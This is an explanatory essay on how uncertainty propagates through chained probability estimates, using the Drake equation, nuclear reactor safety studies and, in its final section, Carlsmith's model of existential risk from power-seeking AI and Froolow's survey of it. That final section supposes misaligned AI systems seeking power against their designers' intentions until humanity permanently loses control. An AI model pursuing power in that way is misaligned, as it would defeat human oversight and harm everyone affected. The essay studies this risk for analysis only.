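In the last row, each factor is e^(-Z²/2), where Z is a random draw from a standard bell curve. The product of two such factors is exactly uniform. Each factor has a mean of 0.71 and falls below 0.1 only 3% of the time, so both tend to lie closer to 1 than f does. An analyst who instead gives every new step a uniform distribution is assuming a different distribution for f, perhaps without noticing.

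Lognormal factors behave similarly. A factor with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude can be split into two independent factors with standard deviations of about 35 each. If each had a standard deviation of 50 instead, their product would have a standard deviation of about 71.

*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) describes the Drake equation as a chain of nested proportions. For example, the share of all people who were born in Sydney equals the share born in Australia times the share of those born in Australia who were born in Sydney. Splitting the proportion this way doesn't change how many people come from Sydney. The paper adds that some ways of splitting a proportion call for priors that depend on one another.

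Lumina tried a more detailed origin-of-life factor, split into time, volume and reaction rate, which raised the chance that N is below 1 from 48% to 84%. This rise is mainly due to a lower median rather than the splitting problem. The medians of the three new ranges multiply to about 10^-70 expected origins of life per planet, while the single distribution had a median of 1. One factor with the lower median and a similar spread would have given much the same answer. Lumina also doubted that the three quantities were any easier to estimate.

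### Other distributions for the origin of life

Fodor's more serious objection is to the lognormal distribution for the rate at which life begins. He sees no clear reason for a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, and considers protein folding a poor guide because early life may have relied on unidentified catalysts. The table compares the published result with the results he and Lumina obtained.

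| Treatment of f_l | Source | N below 1 | N below 10^-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal rate, as published | Sandberg and colleagues | 52% | 38% |
| Lognormal rate, rebuilt | Fodor | 47% | 26% |
| Log-uniform, with a range from published estimates | Fodor | 50% | 0.004% |
| Log-uniform from 0.01 to 1, with other factors also changed | Fodor | 6% | 0.000% |
| Fixed at 16% | Lumina | 17% | not reported |
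| Beta distribution with a mean of 9% | Lumina | 23% | not reported |

Fodor's rebuilt figures probably differ from the published ones because of the same mismatch of units that affected Lumina's model.

Fodor concludes that the paper's effect vanishes once f_l gets the same treatment as the other factors. His numbers support this only for the observable universe, where the chance of being alone falls from 26% to 0.004%. For the galaxy it stays at 50%. The 6% in his preferred model also reflects other changes, such as counting habitable moons, which allows up to 100 habitable bodies per system. Changing only f_l in the paper's model, to his range of 0.01 to 1, gives about a 20% chance that N is below 1. N can then never fall below 10^-7, so his range rules out an empty observable universe by assumption.

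Lumina also called the paper's range implausibly large. In Lumina's reconstruction, the middle half of the distribution ran from about 10^-15 to 10^14 origins of life per planet. With the paper's stated standard deviation, it would run from about 10^-34 to 10^34. Lumina still judged the main conclusion robust, because its milder alternatives also left a sizeable chance of an empty galaxy.

The extreme tail matters much more when the model includes other galaxies. In a discussion of the Lumina article, one reader argued that even with an 84% chance that the Milky Way is empty, other civilizations almost certainly exist among the 2,000 galaxies of the Virgo supercluster. Another replied that this holds only if the unknown factor varies independently from galaxy to galaxy. If the unknown is how hard it is for chemistry to produce life, the answer is the same everywhere. Rerunning the model for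 2,000 galaxies lowered the chance that there are no other civilizations only from 84% to 81%. With f_l fixed at 100%, that chance fell from 10% to 0.05%.

Fodor also checked the lowest published estimates of f_l and f_i, which supply the lower tail in the paper's resampling of the literature. He could trace six of them and found that the paper had misreported four. One of the other two, from 1965, was an estimate of the probability of humans evolving in their present form. These problems weaken the support for the resampling estimate of a 10% chance that the observable universe is empty. They have less bearing on the paper's own distributions, which are based on chemistry.

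### Does newer evidence narrow the range?

Fodor's lower limit of 1% for f_l relies on how early life appeared on Earth. He cites a 2002 analysis by Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis, who put the probability of life on a similar planet above 13% with 95% confidence. According to Brewer and colleagues, an unintentionally informative prior produced most of that result. They instead examine how well each rate λ predicts the date at which life began:

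L(λ) = λe^(-λt_a) / (1 - e^(-λt_now))

Here t_a is the time life took to appear, about 0.5 billion years, and t_now is the age of the Earth, about 4.5 billion. The denominator is there because observers can only find that life began before they did. The likelihood peaks at about two origins per billion years. At lower rates it levels off at 30% of the peak, so the early start favours the best-fitting rate over an arbitrarily low one by only about three to one. Including the date humans appeared, within a habitable period of ten billion years, raises the ratio to about seven to one.

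Kipping's *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (2020) compares a fast and a slow origin of life, allowing for the time that intelligence needs to evolve. It found that fossil evidence favoured a fast origin by at least three to one. His *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (2025) uses an earlier date, from a 2024 study that placed the last common ancestor of all living things at 4.2 billion years ago. This raises the ratio to about 13 to one.

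This timing evidence is the best reason to revise the 2018 percentages. Changing the paper's roughly even odds between common and rare life to 13 to one in favour of common life would lower the chance that N is below 1 from 52% to about 16%, and the chance that it is below 10^-10 from 38% to about 5%. Kipping cautions that the new date may not hold up and that Earth-like conditions may themselves be rare, in which case some of the uncertainty moves from f_l to n_e. The update makes very low values of N less probable but does not narrow their range, because the timing evidence cannot distinguish a low rate from an extremely low one.

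Chemistry gives a separate reason to take that tail seriously. Totani (2019), in *Emergence of life in an inflationary universe*, supposes that life began when RNA's building blocks, called nucleotides, joined at random into a molecule able to copy itself. He calculates how many stars it would take for this to happen once. A molecule of 21 nucleotides would form around a typical star, and one of 32 somewhere in the observable universe, which has about 10^22 stars. But he thinks self-copying needs at least 40 to 100 nucleotides. That would take 10^39 stars for 40 nucleotides and about 10^167 for 100, a difference of 128 orders of magnitude. He sees no conflict with life on Earth, since the whole universe probably extends far beyond the part we can observe.

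A laboratory result has since changed one of these inputs. *A small polymerase ribozyme that can synthesize itself and its complementary strand* (Gianni, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) describes QT45, a 45-nucleotide RNA molecule that can build RNA. Earlier molecules with this ability had more than 150 nucleotides, according to *The Non-Coding RNA Journal Club*. In Totani's formula, shortening the molecule from 150 nucleotides to 45 reduces the number of stars required from about 10^320 to 10^50.

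That is still far more than the observable universe contains, but the formula assumes that only one sequence works and that nucleotides join one at a time. QT45 builds RNA from ready-made groups of three. If these triplets had been as plentiful on the early Earth as Totani assumes single nucleotides were, a generous assumption, a few million stars would be enough. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, where the team works, says RNAs of this kind are probably much more abundant than researchers had expected. The review *Brave new RNA world(s)* is more cautious, describing QT45's self-copying as partial and treating the frequency of such molecules among random sequences as an open question that experiments can now address.

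The newer work makes a fast origin of life more probable but has not produced an agreed lower limit for f_l. Some estimates change by tens or hundreds of orders of magnitude when one assumption changes, which is hard to reconcile with a range as narrow as Fodor's.

### Factors that rise and fall together

Before the 2018 paper, Verendel and Häggström showed in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity* (2015) that assuming that factors are independent can reverse a conclusion. They consider three probabilities: r, that a suitable planet develops primitive life; s, that primitive life leads to a civilization like ours; and q, that such a civilization becomes visible across the observable universe. They ask how discovering primitive life elsewhere should change the estimate of q, given that nobody has seen such a civilization.

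If the probabilities r, s and q are independent, finding primitive life is bad news, because it raises the estimate of r and the estimate of q must then fall to explain the silence. Verendel and Häggström get this result with both uniform and log-uniform priors. But if r, s and q are always equal, because some universes favour complexity at every stage and others don't, finding primitive life raises the estimate of q. Verendel and Häggström consider perfect correlation too extreme, but show that the estimate of q still rises when the prior allows a small chance of any other combination.

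Verendel and Häggström are concerned with a shared unknown that links the factors. The correlation check in the 2018 paper doesn't fully address this concern because it covered only links between different planets.

A link between the rate at which life begins and the other six factors could not change the paper's headline figure much. If the product of those six factors rises and falls in perfect step with that rate, the chance that N is below 1 drops from 52% to about 47%. If the two move in exactly opposite directions, it rises to about 57%. The effect is small because the origin of life is so uncertain that the other factors rarely determine whether the galaxy is empty.

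Correlation between the parameters is a bigger problem for the paper's conclusion that the silence should hardly change estimates of L. If planets where life seldom starts also tend to produce short-lived civilizations, evidence that life is rare would lower the estimate of L as well.

### Priors for unknown orders of magnitude

The physicist Max Tegmark reached a conclusion similar to the 2018 paper's using almost no biology. *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (Lacki 2016) retells his argument that nobody knows even the order of magnitude of the probability that intelligence arises on a planet, so every order of magnitude should get equal weight. The observable universe has about 10^21 suitable planets, so other intelligent life is likely only if the probability is above roughly 10^-21. Since it could just as well be 10^-100 or lower, we are probably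 alone.

The problem is that the prior has no set lower limit, and the result depends on the limit chosen. With a limit of 10^-100, the chance that other civilizations exist is about 21%, and with 10^-1000 it is about 2%. Lacki considers an extreme limit of around 10^(-10^122), based on the number of possible states of the observable universe. The chance would then be so small that no evidence could persuade someone who held this prior that other civilizations exist. Even after an apparent contact, they would always consider fraud or hallucination more likely.

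Lacki's alternative starts from uncertainty about the number of conditions that intelligence requires. If it requires k independent conditions, each with a probability of one half, its probability is 2^(-k). Ten conditions make it about one in a thousand, and 100 make it about 10^-30. What Lacki calls a log log prior gives equal weight to each order of magnitude of k, so it is uniform over the logarithm of the logarithm of the probability. With a lower limit based on the number of possible genomes, this prior gives an 18% chance of aliens in the observable universe. Other assumptions give between 1.4% and 47%, and the lowest figure corresponds to the extreme limit that made Tegmark's prior unusable.

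Sandberg and colleagues reply that they didn't need such an abstract starting point, because their range comes from scientific uncertainty about particular processes. That is an advantage, but their choice of distribution still matters, because the data are too weak to correct it. In *Beyond Mediocrity*, Balbi and Lingam (2023) tested how tightly the existence of life on Earth constrains f_l. Assuming 10,000 habitable worlds in the galaxy, they calculated a 95% confidence lower bound on f_l of 4.9% with a uniform prior, 0.0055% with a log-uniform prior, and 3.6 × 10^-15 with a prior that strongly favours small values. The last bound is barely above 10^-15, the minimum value they allowed in all three priors.

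Some readers of the Lumina article objected that the 2018 paper should have updated on humanity's own existence, which is more probable if life is common. Brewer and colleagues show that the effect of this update depends heavily on the rule used. One rule uses the probability that someone with exactly your memories exists somewhere. Under a log-uniform prior, it makes you 99.9% sure that life arises on more than one in a thousand suitable planets, even before you observe any planets. Brewer and colleagues reject that conclusion as presumptuous. Their own rule also accounts for the chance of being that particular observer out of everyone who exists, and it excludes only probabilities of life arising that are so low that there would probably be no observers. Philosophers still disagree about which kind of rule is right, and the 2018 result needs something close to the second.

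### Whether the paper avoids the question

Another commenter on the Lumina article accused Sandberg and colleagues of sidestepping the dispute between optimists, who believe that none of the factors is extremely small, and pessimists, who believe that at least one is. Giving each side a 50% chance of being right produces a 50% chance that we are alone, but it doesn't show which side is right.

This objection describes the calculation fairly, and the paper does not explain why there are no aliens. But the paradox was that their absence seemed almost impossible given what scientists knew, and that claim requires being nearly certain that every factor is reasonably large. Someone who thinks there is even a 10% chance that life is too rare for a second civilization in the galaxy must also put the chance that we are alone in the galaxy at about 10% or more, however high their mean for N. That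 reasoning doesn't depend on the lognormal curve or its spread of 50 orders of magnitude, but the 52% and 38% figures do, and nobody has yet measured anything that would fix them.

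## Reactor safety studies and the regulator's choice of the mean

Nuclear engineers assigned distributions to the failure probabilities in their risk models about three decades before Maccone did the same for the factors in the Drake equation. No commercial reactor had yet suffered a core melt, so they had to estimate the frequency of core melts from the failure rates of pumps, valves and generators. For reactors, taking uncertainty into account raised the estimated risk. Using median failure rates gives a risk estimate below the mean, and so does treating a single unknown failure rate as several independent ones.

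### The 1975 Reactor Safety Study

In October 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American power reactors, issued the *Reactor Safety Study*, usually known as WASH-1400. A team led by the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen produced the study, which the NRC now describes as the first full-scope use of probabilistic risk assessment, a method that examines both the probability of accidents and their consequences. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes earlier estimates of accident probabilities as wildly inconsistent.

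The team worked with trees of events joined by "and" and "or". Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), who reviewed the study in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, give the example of a pipe with two open valves in parallel. Both valves must fail before the flow stops, so the analyst multiplies their failure probabilities. If either of two faults would be enough to cause a failure, the analyst adds their probabilities, which is nearly exact when both are small. The frequency of a core melt is therefore a sum of many products, and each product is a chain like those in earlier sections.

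The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Failure Data, Appendix III to Reactor Safety Study* (1975) explains why the study team used distributions. Precise point estimates would have required records for components of the same type, make, specification and working environment, and such records were scarce. The team instead combined military, NASA, industrial and nuclear data, which generally agreed only to within one or two orders of magnitude. The team considered this good enough because it wanted the final risk only to the nearest order of magnitude.

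For each failure rate, the team chose a range that covered about 90% of the data points and rounded its ends to the nearest half power of ten. It then fitted a lognormal distribution with its 5th and 95th percentiles at those ends. The resulting curves reflect the team's ignorance, but they also reflect real differences between plants, because the results had to apply to 100 reactors.

### From the median to the mean

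For an emergency diesel generator, the team put the rate of failure while running under load between 0.0003 and 0.03 per hour. These are the 5th and 95th percentiles of a lognormal distribution, so the median is their geometric mean, 0.003 per hour, and the 95th percentile is ten times the median.

In a normal distribution the 95th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations above the median. The standard deviation of the logarithm is therefore

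s = ln(10) / 1.645 = 1.40

and the ratio of mean to median is

e^(s²/2) = e^0.98 = 2.7

The mean is therefore about 0.008 failures per hour. Using the median as the best estimate would give three expected failures in 1,000 hours of running, whereas the mean of the same curve gives eight. About three quarters of the probability lies below the mean, and the top 5% contributes 40% of the mean.

The rule that independent distributions leave the mean of a product unchanged gives no protection here, because the original point estimates were medians.

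Medians also give the wrong total wherever a tree has an "or", because the sum of the medians is generally not the median of the sum. Suppose 100 independent accident sequences each have a median frequency of one in a million per year, with the same spread as the diesel's failure rate. Adding the medians gives 100 in a million per year. The mean total is 266 in a million, and because the highs and lows of so many sequences largely cancel, the true total is very unlikely to be as low as 100.

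### What the Lewis review found

WASH-1400 summarized its lognormal distributions by their medians and attached an uncertainty factor of 5 to its results. In 1977 the Commission appointed a group, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review the study. The group supported the method but found the error bounds "greatly understated". It could not say how much larger than 5 the factor should be, or whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low.

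Lewis and colleagues gave several reasons. The data were thin, and the study team had left some uncertainties out of the final error estimate, including those about how containment might fail. The team had also studied only two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others without allowing for the extra uncertainty. In the boiling water reactor it studied, an automatic pump shutdown cut the calculated probability of one type of core melt by a factor of ten, but many of the other reactors lacked this feature.

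The reviewers treated the study's use of medians as a problem of clarity more than statistics, and thought it should not have become a major issue. Some readers had mistaken the medians for means and concluded that the study predicted fewer failures than it did, but anyone who knows a lognormal's median and spread can calculate its mean.

That is correct only if the stated spread is correct, and the reviewers denied that it was. If the factor of 5 is the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median, the mean is 1.6 times the median. The mean is 2.7 times the median if the factor should have been 10, and 8.5 times if it should have been 30. In a television interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis said that his group had no reason to think the study had misjudged the risk in either direction, but was sure it had understated the uncertainty. But for a lognormal distribution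 with a given median, understating the uncertainty also understates the mean.

The group was much harsher about a calculation in which the team had used a geometric mean. The team wanted the probability that three adjacent control rods in a boiling water reactor would all fail. It did not know how often a single fault would disable all three, so it calculated two extremes:

- If the rods fail independently, the probability is the cube of the figure for one rod, or about one in a trillion.
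- If all the rods fail in 1% of the cases in which one does, the probability is about one in a million.

The team multiplied the two results and took the square root, which gave one in a billion. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that a plain average would have given roughly one in a million, a thousand times higher. They saw no reason to accept the lognormal distribution used to justify the square root, or to think the two extremes were equally far from the truth.

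Even if the lognormal is accepted, the team's answer is doubtful because one in a billion is then the median. If the two extremes are the 5th and 95th percentiles, as in the study's failure data, the mean is about seven in a million, which is higher than the pessimistic extreme. A lognormal spanning six orders of magnitude gets nearly all of its mean from a tail that no data support, so using the mean instead of the median would not have made this calculation reliable. For such cases, the reviewers advised giving only upper and lower bounds and carrying them through to the final result.

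They preferred a different estimate, based on operating experience, for failure of the whole emergency shutdown system. The Commission's staff knew of one case in 659 reactor-years in which a test had found the system inoperable. With monthly tests, such a fault would go undetected for about two weeks on average. The probability that the system is out of order when needed is then about 6 in 100,000, four to five times the WASH-1400 figure.

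The Commission largely accepted the review. WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, quotes the Commission as saying that it did not regard the study's numerical estimate of overall accident risk as reliable. The nuclear industry was less critical. According to *WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction* (1981), the utilities' research institute, EPRI, had concluded that the error bounds were perhaps understated, but not necessarily "greatly". Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* estimated that the study's mean was most likely too high by a factor of 12 and its error bars too small by a factor of 13. If so, the study overstated the risk and greatly understated its uncertainty, so finding that the error bars are too small does not show whether the estimate itself is too high or too low.

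The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's next major study, NUREG-1150, examined severe accidents at five plants, where WASH-1400 had examined two in detail. The Commission said the draft updated, extended and improved on the earlier work. Lewis and colleagues had called the peer review of WASH-1400 inadequate. In June 1989 the Commission formed a special committee to review the new draft's methods and conclusions, because it expected to rely on the results in its policy on severe accidents.

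### One failure rate shared by several components

Reactors have spare pumps and generators so that one failure does not disable a vital system. If each of two identical pumps fails to start with probability X, and the failures are independent, the probability that both fail is X². This calculation is harder when X is uncertain.

Suppose that in nine plants out of ten, each of two pumps fails once in 1,000 starts, and in the tenth plant each fails once in ten. The average failure probability is 1.09%, and squaring it puts the chance that both pumps fail at about one in 8,400. But in the tenth plant both pumps fail once in 100 attempts, so the average over all ten plants is about one in 1,000. Squaring the average understates the risk by a factor of about eight because it treats the two pumps as if they came from separately chosen plants, when they share the same plant and its failure rate.

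The same arithmetic applies to a single plant whose failure rate nobody knows. The mean of the product is E[X²], not E[X]², and the covariance term in the rule for products is simply the variance of X. For a lognormal, the ratio of E[X²] to E[X]² is e^(s²), which is 7.1 when the 95th percentile is ten times the median. If the median failure probability is one in 1,000, the three possible calculations give:

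| Calculation | Probability that both pumps fail |
|---|---|
| Multiply the medians | 1 in a million |
| Multiply the means | 7 in a million |
| Average X² over the distribution | 50 in a million |

Engineers call this dependence the state-of-knowledge correlation. The Commission's guidance cites *Pitfalls in Risk Calculations*, a 1981 paper by George Apostolakis and Stan Kaplan. To account for the correlation, a Monte Carlo simulation should draw one value of X and use it for every component that has the same failure rate. A program that draws a separate value for each pump will produce 7 in a million, however many draws it makes.

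This differs from a common-cause failure, in which one event, such as an earthquake, disables several components. Even when pumps of the same type have no common hazard, the analyst's uncertainty about the reliability of that type applies to all of them.

The effect grows quickly with the number of components. For three pumps, the mean of the product is 357 times the product of the means. But nearly a quarter of that mean comes from impossible values of X, above 100%, so a lognormal is no longer a safe choice. The spread also needs more care than the WASH-1400 team thought. It reported that its results changed little if a range covered 85% or 95% of the possibilities instead of 90%. That is true of a single median, which stays the same, but means can change substantially. For a range of two orders of magnitude, raising the assumed coverage from 85% to 95% reduces the mean for one pump from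 3.6 to 2.0 times the median, and the mean for a pair sharing one rate by a factor of ten.

### Comparing the mean with the safety goals

The Commission set out its safety goals in a policy statement in August 1986. The goals and their numerical objectives define an acceptable risk from nuclear plants as 0.1% of the other risks the public faces. Regulators usually work with two substitutes that are easier to calculate. They use core damage frequency in place of an individual's risk of a fatal cancer years after an accident, and large early release frequency in place of the risk of death soon after one.

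The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), better known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, covers changes that an operator wants to make to the terms on which it holds a plant's licence. The guidelines for core damage are:

| Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor-year | How the Commission treats the request |
|---|---|
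| Less than 1 in a million | Considers it without requiring a calculation of the plant's total |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the plant's total is reasonably shown to be below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Does not normally consider it |

If there are signs that the total is well above one in 10,000, the focus shifts to reducing it, even for the smallest increases. For large early releases, each threshold is ten times lower.

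The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tells analysts to carry the uncertainty in the inputs through the model and compare the mean of the output distribution with these thresholds. It explains this only briefly, saying that means are the appropriate measure because of how it developed the guidelines. The choice fits the goals behind the guidelines, because a person's chance of dying in an accident next year, given what the analyst knows, depends on the mean of the possible accident frequencies. In the same way, the chance of heads on the next toss of a bent coin is the mean of the distribution over its possible long-run frequencies of heads.

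An operator must also account for the state-of-knowledge correlation when calculating the mean, unless it first shows that the correlation is unimportant to the decision. For example, it could show that most of the risk comes from sequences in which no two failures depend on the same parameter.

The rule has no separate limit on the spread, but the spread affects the result through the mean. Suppose two plants each have a median core damage frequency of 2 in 100,000 per year. If the first plant's 95th percentile is five times its median, its mean is about 3 in 100,000, below the guideline of 10 in 100,000. If the second plant's 95th percentile is 30 times its median, its mean is about 17 in 100,000, above the guideline, even though the analyst is 78% confident that the true frequency is below it. A rule based on medians would treat the two plants alike, whereas the mean rule counts the second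 plant's uncertainty against it. The second plant's operator could lower the mean by collecting better data, as long as the data didn't point to a higher frequency.

The Commission considers the mean adequate only for parameter uncertainty. It divides structural uncertainty into model uncertainty and completeness uncertainty, which concerns risks that the analysis leaves out. Analysts can sometimes include model uncertainty in the mean. For earthquakes, they weight the competing hazard models and include all of them in the distribution. More often they choose one model, and the operator must then show that reasonable alternatives would not significantly change the result. The closer the result is to a threshold, the more detail the Commission expects.

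Risks missing from the model are harder to deal with. If the model omits a hazard, such as fire, the operator can extend the analysis, argue that the omitted risk is small, or design the proposed change so that it does not affect that hazard. But there is no accepted method for analyzing some influences on safety, such as the performance of the organization running the plant. Lewis and colleagues had disagreed about how much such gaps might matter. Some thought that unidentified accident sequences could raise the WASH-1400 estimate by a small multiple at most. One member of the group, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could show with high confidence that the probability of a core melt was well below the upper limit implied by operating experience, then a few hundred reactor-years.

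For this reason the Commission does not let the calculated mean alone decide a case. It describes the thresholds as approximate and deliberately draws blurred lines between them. It also requires safety margins and several independent layers of protection, whatever the calculated risk. When confidence in the analysis is low, an operator can introduce a change gradually and monitor the equipment to catch any deterioration before it becomes dangerous. The Commission acknowledges that it could have allowed larger increases in risk and still protected the public adequately. It chose stricter limits partly because of the uncertainties and partly because new safety problems were still emerging in a mature industry.

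## A survey-based simulation of AI catastrophe risk

The step probabilities in AI risk models are personal judgments, because nobody has records of the events that would lead to an AI catastrophe as nuclear engineers had for pump and valve failures. The best-known set appears in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization. A year later, a health economist writing as Froolow asked 42 people to estimate the probabilities in a similar chain of steps and applied the resampling method of "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" to their answers. The usual calculation gave a risk of 18.7%, and the simulation gave 1.6%.

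### The Carlsmith chain

Carlsmith asks how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. His argument concerns what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and understand reasonably well what they could achieve by gaining power over people. He calls a system misaligned if problems with its objectives would lead it to seek power in ways its designers did not intend.

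| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
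| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two steps at 40% lower the total the most. If both were 80%, the product would be about 21%. On step 3, Carlsmith expects it to be very hard to build a system that would not seek power in any circumstances. But a system only has to behave well in the circumstances it meets, and he thinks testing, regulation and the threat of liability would discourage companies from deploying systems whose safety is in doubt. On step 5, he points out that $1 trillion in damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, is far short of the defeat of humanity. Governments and companies might well respond in time, though he considers that far from certain.

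### Carlsmith's ranges and caveats

Carlsmith calls his numbers unstable. His best guess for the total moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. When he tried low estimates for the steps and then high ones, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. This range doesn't require extreme inputs, since six steps at 46% each multiply to about 1%, and six at 86% each to about 40%.

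He also tried a rough simulation that sampled each step from a range. This narrowed the results a little, but he warned that it missed some kinds of correlation. Independent draws seldom put all six steps near the top of their ranges at once. Moving every step in the same direction treats them as perfectly correlated, which would be right if a single unknown, such as the general difficulty of controlling advanced AI, determined them all.

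Carlsmith discusses three ways in which a chain of this kind can mislead:

- People may not fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened, and so may treat the steps as less correlated than they are.
- People may be reluctant to give any step a very high probability, in which case every added step lowers the total.
- The catastrophe may happen even if one of the steps does not.

As a partial check on the first two, he rewrote the argument with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. He doubted that this proved much, because he was used to thinking in the original six steps and had tried to keep his numbers consistent. He also noted that fewer steps carry the opposite danger of hiding how many things must happen.

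Because of the third problem, Carlsmith's product is a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, if the step probabilities are right. For example, researchers might build APS systems out of curiosity, without strong incentives, or release a misaligned one by accident. He would add perhaps one or two percentage points for such cases. He leaves out catastrophes in which people use AI to do harm. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) reject the use of a single multiplication to cover all these dangers. They analyse separate pathways and don't estimate a total.

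In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% without publishing new step probabilities. Greater confidence that APS systems will arrive (step 1) cannot explain the whole change, because the product would be only 7.9% even if that step were certain. He must have raised the probability of a later step or his allowance for scenarios outside the chain.

His most recent public estimate is similar. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a November 2025 post about joining the AI company, he gives a "double-digit" probability that the technology such companies are building will destroy humanity's entire future. This estimate has no 2070 deadline and is not broken into steps, so it is not strictly an update of the 5%.

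### Froolow's survey

Froolow wrote *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022) for a contest in which the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, offered prizes for arguments that would change its views on AI. The fund put the probability of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at 15%, given that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI). Froolow searched online forums for models that set out both the steps to catastrophe and their probabilities, and found only Carlsmith's model and ten reviews of it in which the reviewers gave their own probabilities.

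The contest asked a slightly different question, so Froolow changed the chain. The new version assumes that AGI is built, sets no deadline, and adds a step to exclude deliberate misuse. Froolow then surveyed readers of three websites popular with people who worry about AI risk: Astral Codex Ten, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Of the 42 respondents, 14 described themselves as at least marginally expert. The table gives the average answers, calculated with the geometric mean of odds.

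| Step, given the earlier ones | All respondents | Self-described experts |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned AI is at first much harder to build than misaligned AI that still looks attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI meets inputs that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
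| The damage grows until humanity permanently loses power | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six averages | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Average answer when asked for the overall risk directly | 23.2% | 39.1% |

The experts and the full group disagree most about the fifth step, which is whether people could contain a dangerous AI. Measured in logarithms, this step accounts for about three fifths of the difference in their totals, and the step about deliberate misuse accounts for most of the rest. Froolow overstates the fifth step's share by attributing almost all of the difference to it.

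That step is also the most questionable change to the chain. Froolow added it believing that Carlsmith's total included misuse, but Carlsmith had already excluded misuse by counting, in his fourth and fifth steps, only power that AI systems seek against their designers' intentions. Froolow's step goes further and removes every case in which somebody gives AGI a catastrophic task, even if a different system would have escaped control anyway. The averages for the other five steps multiply to 29.9%.

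Froolow names other weaknesses in the survey. Respondents understood "alignment" in different ways, and only some assumed that no other catastrophe would come first. They also could not give a range, and some said their views on a step had two separate peaks, which a single number could not express.

### The simulation

Froolow made 5,000 runs, resampling across the respondents. Each run took one person's answer for the first step, another's for the second, and so on, and multiplied the six numbers. With 42 answers per step, there are about 5.5 billion possible combinations, of which only 42 are the complete views of a real respondent.

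The geometric mean of odds across the runs was 1.6%, and the arithmetic mean was 9.65%. Just over half of the runs fell below 3%, which the Future Fund had given as an example of an estimate low enough to substantially change its plans. About 5% of the runs gave a risk of 50% or more. These runs contribute at least 2.5 of the 9.65 percentage points in the arithmetic mean, while the half below 3% contribute at most 1.5.

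Froolow explains the low figures by arguing that high and low draws do not cancel out in a chain of probabilities. Suppose a typical answer is 60% at each step. Four draws of 60% followed by one of 10% give a product of 1.3%, and even a draw of 100% at the sixth step cannot raise it. In Froolow's account, people who reason intuitively about such chains overestimate the risk because they expect high and low draws to balance.

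This describes a typical run well, but not the average. Suppose that five steps are fixed at 60% and the sixth is equally likely to be 20% or 100%, which also averages 60%. The product is then either 1.6% or 7.8%. The mean of those is 4.7%, the same as for six steps of 60%, because the low draw reduces the product by as much as the high draw raises it, about three percentage points. The geometric mean does fall, to 3.5%.

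### What the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% compares

The 18.7% and the 1.6% both use the geometric mean of odds, but at different stages of the calculation. For the 18.7%, Froolow averaged the answers to each step and then multiplied the six averages. For the 1.6%, Froolow multiplied first and then averaged the products. One of the essay's readers predicted that with arithmetic means the two orders would agree, and Froolow checked:

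| Type of average | Average each step, then multiply | Multiply, then average the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 18.7% | 1.6% |
| Arithmetic mean | 9.74% | 9.65% |

The second row follows from the rule that the mean of a product of independent factors equals the product of their means. Froolow attributed the small remaining difference to missing survey answers, but it is also smaller than the random error expected in 5,000 runs. The simulation therefore did not change the mean, which an analyst could have found without it by multiplying the six factors' means.

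The ordinary geometric mean also obeys a product rule, so using it at both stages would also have produced no fall, with a result slightly below 1.6% each time. The geometric mean of odds does not obey this rule, as the earlier example with steps of 10% or 90% showed.

The order matters because the geometric mean of odds gives extra weight to answers close to 0% or 100%. Most people put most of the steps above 50%, and some put them very close to 100%, so averaging the answers to each step this way tends to push the estimate up. For example, answers of 50%, 99% and 99.99% have an arithmetic mean of 83% but a geometric mean of odds equivalent to 99%. After multiplication, most of the results are small and some are tiny, so averaging them the same way pulls the estimate down.

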